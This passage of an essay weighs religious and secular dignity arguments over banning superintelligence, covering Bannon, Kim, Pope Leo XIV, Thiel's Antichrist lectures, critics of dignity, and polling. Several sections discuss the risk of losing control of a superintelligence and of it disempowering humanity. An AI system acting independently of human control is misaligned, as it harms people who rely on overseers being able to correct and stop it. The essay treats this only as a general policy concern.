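The last of these charges may explain the one before it. A doctor who gave patients a risky drug without asking them would wrong them, and would have even less excuse if a safer drug worked as well. Moore may similarly think it immoral to impose the risk of superintelligence on everyone when more limited tools could bring the same benefits. If so, his objection depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and what limited tools can do, and it would weaken if only a superintelligence could cure some terrible disease. He may instead think it wrong in itself to make a machine more intelligent than its makers.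 That would be closer to a dignity argument in the strict sense, but he would still have to say who is wronged.

Walter Kim asks for less in the same release. He warns against a race to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open whether he would accept superintelligence built within such parameters. Most of his comment is about the good that AI could do and the danger of losing control.

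Kim gives his theological reasons in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a 2026 op-ed for the Wall Street Journal. He points out that in the ancient Near East the image of God legitimized the power of kings. Genesis extends that royal dignity to everyone, "man and woman, slave and sovereign", so a king could no longer claim to rule because he alone resembled a god.

Kim uses this to argue that technology should serve human worth, but it could also support an argument against rule by superintelligence. If a king's supposed likeness to a god gives him no right to rule his equals, then greater intelligence gives a machine no such right, and owning the machine gives its owner none either. An opponent could reply that people defer to those who know more, as passengers do to a pilot, without losing dignity. But passengers choose to board and can leave when the plane lands. Equality in Kim's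 sense would likewise allow people to delegate decisions to a superintelligence, but only if they could take them back.

The faith leaders' meetings that Kim describes were about ethical standards for AI in general. In October 2025, the month Kim signed the Statement, a multifaith coalition met at the Vatican and signed a Joint Statement on AI Ethics. It has five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and "the common good of human dignity". In late May 2026 the group met again in Athens and invited other faith leaders to help develop and apply these principles.

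A superintelligence could be accurate, transparent, private and secure, so only the fifth principle gives a religious critic much basis for opposing it. Even that principle could be endorsed by people who disagree about superintelligence. Kim writes that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". This is compatible with signing the Statement, since regulation can block one dangerous kind of development and allow others. But it suggests that he signed to keep AI under moral direction, not because he thinks superintelligence could never be acceptable.

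### The charge of populist tactics

Critics of Bannon suspect that he has another motive. Stokes argues in Blaze Media that populists on the right and left raise water, electricity and jobs mainly "to weaken the billionaires' grip on the reins of power". His best example is water. Bannon often tells reporters that AI is draining the aquifers, but Stokes estimates that all American data centres together account for about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption, and that golf courses use about thirty times as much. If Stokes is right, Bannon is willing to use a weak argument when it hurts people he opposes.

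Stokes, however, thinks the religious language is sincere, writing that the populists' "real aims are spiritual". Salon suggests that Bannon may have a more worldly motive, his struggle with Musk for influence over Trump. The rivalry is real (Bannon has called on Trump to nationalize Musk's company SpaceX), but it doesn't explain why Bannon also attacks Altman and Amodei, or why he told the Harvard students that much of the public would happily ask for the chip.

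The argument about parents and enhancement doesn't depend on Bannon's motives, which matter more for predicting how long he will support a prohibition. If populists took over the AI companies, his complaint about oligarchs would lose its force, but his complaint about changing the species would not. To learn which complaint matters more to him, an ally could ask whether he would accept superintelligence under a government he trusted.

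### End-times prophecy

Bannon has also said on his podcast that the Antichrist "is actually being built today in these research labs", according to Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA*. The same article cites a 2025 book by Jason Beam, who identifies the Antichrist with artificial superintelligence. Stokes is a Christian who believes in supernatural evil, but he compares such talk to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire.

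Allen told Salon that he didn't think Bannon meant the four horsemen literally. But when Bannon calls transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, Allen thinks Bannon means it far more literally than Allen would. Bannon also says AI developers are "summoning the demon", a phrase that Musk used in 2014 and that doesn't come from prophecy.

Prophecy is a poor basis for a ban because believers can draw opposite policies from it. Truthdig, which strongly opposes Bannon's movement, notes that the investor Peter Thiel also expects an Antichrist, but identifies it with the kind of world government that might regulate AI. On Thiel's reading, a strong enough international ban could be the Antichrist's work. During the Cold War, some Christians argued against peace with the Soviet Union because they believed a third world war would bring the Second Coming sooner. Someone who thinks superintelligence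 must arrive before Christ returns might likewise see no point in stopping it, or even welcome it.

The image-of-God argument avoids this problem because it concerns what people owe one another now, and a Christian can accept it without any view about when or how the world will end. Kim's op-ed uses it without mentioning the Antichrist, and Moore's comment on the Statement contains no prophecy either. What Bannon said about parents, workers and oligarchs also doesn't depend on his claims about the Antichrist.

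### Supporting Trump while opposing his AI policy

Bannon helped to elect Trump, whose administration has promoted rapid AI development. Shepard and Birnbaum report that the day before the Pro-Human Assembly, Trump called fears that AI is an existential threat "a hoax" and rejected new federal guardrails. Sanders told the audience that the president's ignorance about AI was "truly embarrassing". Bannon said only that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion" of Trump.

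Bannon has still criticised the policy publicly. He has called the administration's alliance with technology companies "crony capitalism", according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*. In January 2026 he told a reporter on his programme that the dispute over AI was "by far the most vicious" fight he had seen in Washington. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) recounts that the reporter had described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention: venture capitalists who wanted faster development on one side, and populists, China hawks and pro-family groups on the other. Voters and broadcasters routinely support leaders they oppose on one issue, and Bannon may have more influence over Trump as an ally than he would as an enemy.

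But Bannon calls AI "the central issue of our time", which makes it harder to treat as one disagreement among many. His preferred remedy also depends on Trump. Bannon wants the president to take executive action because he expects legislation to be "enormously complicated" and slow. A president could act faster than Congress, but he or his successor could revoke the order at any time. The 2025 Statement's two conditions might take decades to meet, and an executive order would be an unreliable way to keep a prohibition in force for that long.

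## Where the dignity arguments divide and whom they persuade

Suppose the world satisfies both of the Statement's conditions. After ten years of tests, nearly every AI scientist agrees that a superintelligence does what its operators intend and stops when they tell it to. Three quarters of the public want it. It designs new drugs, drafts laws for parliaments to vote on, and gives better advice than most people's friends. Nobody has died because of it, and elections go on as before. The people who called for a prohibition would then have to decide whether they still objected.

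The extinction objection would no longer apply if the risk were low enough, and at least one signer who makes it has said so. Mowshowitz writes that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying, or of people losing control over the future, is "very low", though it need not be zero.

Johnnie Moore hasn't discussed such a case, so his answer can only be inferred. He might drop his opposition, since his complaint about control would no longer apply and the prohibition in the statement he signed would end. But people often sign a joint statement because it is the most a coalition can agree on, and his charge of immorality may not depend on control.

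Bannon would probably still object, though this too is an inference. He already expects much of the public to accept brain chips and designer babies, so he would see a large majority in favour of the machine as confirming his prediction. Whether his complaint about oligarchs still applied would depend on who owned the machine.

Leo XIV writes that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the AI's morality, so proof that the operators were in control wouldn't satisfy him. He would also need to know who they were. The encyclical also seems to imply that a machine governed by many institutions might be acceptable if it left people to care for one another, but that a machine whose makers presented it as humanity's successor would not be, no matter how many people had voted for it.

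### Prohibiting superintelligence or directing AI

Anyone who thinks even this machine would be wrong to build has a reason to want a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The machine in the example would stay illegal, but Sanders defended the bill by warning that a superintelligence could act independently of human control, which is not a reason to ban a machine that people had learned to control.

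Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who opposed the Statement, said in an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz that he would have stayed silent if it had called for a permanent ban ("we shouldn't do this ever"). He worried about the words "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under that rule. A ban based on dignity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a safety proof. But it would also rule out the new drugs permanently, and its supporters would have to explain that to patients.

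Some conservatives reject any ban. Townhall's column *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (10 September 2026) argues that the government should concentrate on regulation and security instead. Daniel Castro made a fuller case in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (December 2025), where he says proposals for a ban rest on "speculation, not evidence". He argues that a ban would halt scientific progress, weaken the economy and national security, and break with an American tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate. He prefers oversight through measures such as audits and incident monitoring.

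The charge of speculation has weakened. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the odds of a species-ending catastrophe above 10 percent, and that the company's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown days later. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they come from people who build the systems and would profit from going faster.

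Castro's remedy has a different weakness from the point of view of dignity. Auditors look for failures, so a nursing home with faultless machines would pass even if families had stopped visiting. A critic who worries about this needs rules about what AI is for and who owns it, which is roughly what the Vatican and Walter Kim ask for. Such rules would also cover benefits software and chatbots, which a ban on superintelligence would not. A government could adopt both the rules and the ban. The real disagreement is over whether anyone could still direct a superintelligence once it existed, because people who doubt this have to stop it from being built, while others can govern it like any other technology.

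Either policy requires some agreement about right and wrong. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, argues that regulating AI takes a shared morality that America no longer has, and that the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small. This seems too pessimistic. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out in his exchange with Ball that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". They also didn't need a shared theory of childhood. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. That is true, but it is a problem of enforcement rather than of moral disagreement.

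### A duty to the nation or to all humanity

For many Republicans, the most important duty is to stay ahead of China. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, identifies this as the main argument against regulation and quotes President Trump's concern that losing would put America in "a very bad position". Nicastro calls it the White House's "master rationale". The Republican congressman Brian Babin (2026), in *Trump sees the China threat*, likewise describes AI as a race against China that depends on "smart policy, not government control".

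The argument for winning the race to superintelligence can also rest on dignity. If the Chinese Communist Party had the first controllable superintelligence, it might use the system to dominate other countries, and their citizens would lose any real share in governing themselves. An American could say that his government has a duty to protect him from that. On this view, foreign rule would injure his dignity, and winning the race would prevent it.

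It would not help if living under such a machine is itself the injury. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, made that case to a nationalist audience at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He argued that an American superintelligence would ruin the things Americans value as surely as a Chinese one, so both countries were racing towards the same disaster. Once both governments understood this, he said, neither would want to cheat on a treaty. Miller thus argued from love of country to a worldwide ban without asking his listeners to care about people in China. In the Catholic argument, a worldwide ban follows directly from the equal worth of Chinese and American workers.

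Miller's reasoning about treaties works best when nobody can control a superintelligence. Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner who signed the Statement, made a similar point when he wrote that neither side "wins" by building something it demonstrably cannot control. But in the example scientists have learned to control it, so the first country to build one would gain an enormous advantage, and each government would have a strong reason to cheat. Fear of extinction can persuade a ruler who cares only about his own survival, but to accept the dignity argument he would have to give up power that he could safely use.

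### Whether dignity is too vague to settle policy

Some philosophers and scientists think policy should not be based on dignity. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept" in a 2003 editorial for the British Medical Journal. She argued that appeals to dignity either restate more precise principles, above all respect for persons and their autonomy, or are mere slogans. For instance, people who demand a right to die with dignity often mean that patients should be able to refuse treatment, which they could say without mentioning dignity.

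The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, a 2008 article for The New Republic attacking a collection of essays from the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. Pinker complained that ideas of dignity vary with time and place, that people happily trade dignity for other goods, as when they have a colonoscopy, and that repressive governments and religions invoke it to silence critics. He also accused the essayists of contradicting themselves by claiming both that slavery takes away a person's dignity and that nothing can take it away.

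Pope Leo's distinction between four senses of dignity answers the alleged contradiction. Slavery destroys a person's social dignity and violates an ontological dignity that it cannot remove. The distinction also helps with the colonoscopy example, in which the patient briefly gives up some composure without losing any worth.

In an essay in the collection that Pinker attacked, Leon Kass, who chaired the council until 2005, distinguished the basic dignity that every human being has from the fuller dignity of living a human life well. His earlier work drew on Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose characters are healthy, comfortable and content, yet seem to most readers to live degraded lives. If those readers are right, safety and satisfaction can't be all that matters. Macklin could answer that the state conditions Huxley's characters from before birth and leaves them no choice, so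 their lack of autonomy is enough to explain what went wrong.

The superintelligence that is safe and wanted is a better test than the novel, because the public chooses it freely. If people could also vote to switch it off, Macklin would have little to object to apart from the claims of the minority who voted against it. Kass could still ask whether people who let a machine think for them, advise them and comfort them were living well. That question depends on an idea that autonomy doesn't contain, so dignity isn't useless in Macklin's sense. But Kass would be criticising a way of life that adults had chosen, and liberal societies usually leave such choices alone.

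Courts can apply an idea even when it is vague. Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and in 2006 its Constitutional Court relied on that clause to strike down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes. The judges reasoned that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save others. That case involved a definite act and definite victims, and a critic of superintelligence seeking a similar ruling would find it harder to identify either, at least if the machine were safe.

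### The argument without the image of God

Secular defenders have also tried to make the idea more precise. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) that dignity once meant a noble's high rank, and that modern law has raised everyone to that rank. Kim similarly reads Genesis as extending the dignity of kings to everybody. A non-believer can therefore accept Kim's conclusion that nobody, and presumably no machine, has a natural right to rule, while basing equality on law and history rather than scripture.

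Some secular accounts of dignity are more vulnerable to superintelligence than others. In *Human Dignity* (2011), the political theorist George Kateb separates the equal status of individuals from the stature of the human species, which he bases on capacities that no other species has. A superintelligence wouldn't affect individuals' equal status but could well diminish the species' stature. The Catholic account doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't base worth on ability.

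Non-believers can accept the complaint about gambling with other people's lives, the objection to unaccountable rule, and the worry that people will treat one another worse, but not Bannon's charge of blasphemy or the Vatican's belief that idolatry is a sin against God. They may also find it harder to explain why human worth could never be lost, since they cannot say, as believers do, that God gave it.

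### Invention as a share in God's work

Religion also supplies arguments for building superintelligence. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner described human beings as "created co-creators", whom God made to help shape the future of the world. The Vatican's note on AI describes science and technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in perfecting creation. In November 2025 Leo XIV told people who build AI that technological innovation can be a way of participating in the divine act of creation. On this view, inventing a cure is holy work, and building a superintelligence that found many cures might be the greatest such work yet.

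Leo added that innovation therefore carries ethical and spiritual weight, because every design choice expresses a vision of humanity. The usual reply is likewise that a share in God's work brings responsibility for what one makes and can't justify every invention, since bombs are inventions too. Hefner's phrase also includes the word "created", so his co-creators remain creatures, and a believer can argue that they have no authority to make their own replacement. This argument is less effective against a builder who wants only the cures and doesn't want to replace anyone.

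### Thiel's argument about the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, makes the more unusual religious argument that the danger lies in trying to stop AI. He gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes his warnings about government overreach and a one-world state. He repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and has since published a second essay on the subject with Sam Wolfe.

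Thiel argues that people frightened of nuclear war, climate change and AI will give power to someone who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. To keep that promise, the ruler would need worldwide treaties and common regulations, and eventually a global state that nobody could escape and that would stagnate. According to *EA as Antichrist*, Thiel regards AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, so a ban on AI would remove that option. Arc notes that the Antichrist of biblical and medieval sources takes part in Armageddon, while Thiel's gains power by warning about it.

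In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Thiel calls AI safety researchers "legionnaires" who unwittingly help to build the institutions that the Antichrist would need. Thiel has reportedly extended the charge to Pope Leo because the pope is open to regulating AI. Thiel doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, he and Wolfe list it among the existential dangers that young people understand and fear, and they regret that Pope Benedict XVI didn't teach the young about the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the apocalypse.

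Religious critics have attacked both Peter Thiel's theology and his motives. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, in Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome*, argues that Thiel turns a policy dispute into a cosmic struggle in which anyone who slows technology down is preparing for the Antichrist. Spadaro says this uses theology to fit events into an already slanted design rather than to understand them. The theologian Massimo Faggioli, quoted in nss magazine, says that people who expect every solution from technology, even salvation, have made it their god. Paolo Benanti calls Thiel's career a kind of heresy "against the liberal consensus", which is more a political complaint than a doctrinal one. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, says Thiel's remark that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist is untrue.

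Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his investments. This is a reason for suspicion but doesn't refute him, and Lichtenberg accepts that he may be sincere. A better objection is that Thiel's argument treats even well-designed regulation as serving the Antichrist.

Ball worries that only a global body with nearly unchecked power could enforce a ban on superintelligence, and Thiel's worry is close to this once the theology is removed. The concern is a serious one for anyone who wants a ban for the sake of human freedom. But countries already prohibit chemical weapons by treaty, with international inspectors and no world government. Inspecting data centres might be more intrusive than inspecting chemical plants, but it would still fall well short of world government.

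Thiel's argument can also support the other side. The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, on whom he relies, imagined the Antichrist as a gifted humanitarian who wins the world's gratitude and then its submission. A company that owned the superintelligence in the example, and used it to end war and disease, would fit that description at least as well as a regulator.

### Evidence on persuasion

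The Future of Life Institute published a national American poll with the Statement in October 2025. According to Hardin, 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The release omits the exact questions and the number of respondents. Tegmark's claim in the release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" overstates what the first figure shows, because the other 95 percent would include people who were unsure or wanted slightly more regulation.

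The 64 percent figure is also about safety. Someone who would welcome the machine in the example and someone who would never accept it could both have agreed, so the poll doesn't measure how many people object on grounds of dignity.

Concern about AI seems to depend less on party than one might expect. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. But that answer doesn't show why they were concerned, since a parent worried about homework and a Christian worried about idolatry would both have given it. No published poll appears to compare evangelicals, Catholics and non-religious Americans on whether a safe superintelligence would be acceptable.

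Experiments are more informative than polls here because they can show whether a message changes minds. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. None of the headlines used an argument from dignity, and no known experiment tests one on its own or compares it with messages about jobs and extinction.

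Miller's account of the conference, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, is one speaker's observation. He has found that many people seem oddly unconcerned when he talks about extinction, because it strikes them as speculative or remote. So he spent most of his talk on what would happen if everyone survived, and predicted the ruin of education, work, marriage and religion. He also said that husbands would no longer be breadwinners and that the industry was building a false god. He thought the talk went well because it led to good questions and interviews with conservative media, including one with Joe Allen.

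People who ask questions after a talk are not a fair sample of the audience, and nobody measured what the listeners believed before and after. Miller also made so many arguments that even a measured change wouldn't show which ones worked. Some might put off other religious listeners. For example, Catholics who defend the dignity of migrants would probably dislike his comparison of AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate.

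A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe the same safe superintelligence to several thousand people, randomly assign them to read an argument about jobs, an argument about dignity or no argument, and ask everyone whether the law should forbid it. Another group could read about a version that might kill everyone. Jobs and dignity would be hard to separate, because many people find dignity in their work, but researchers could reduce this problem by including the same guaranteed lifetime income in every description.
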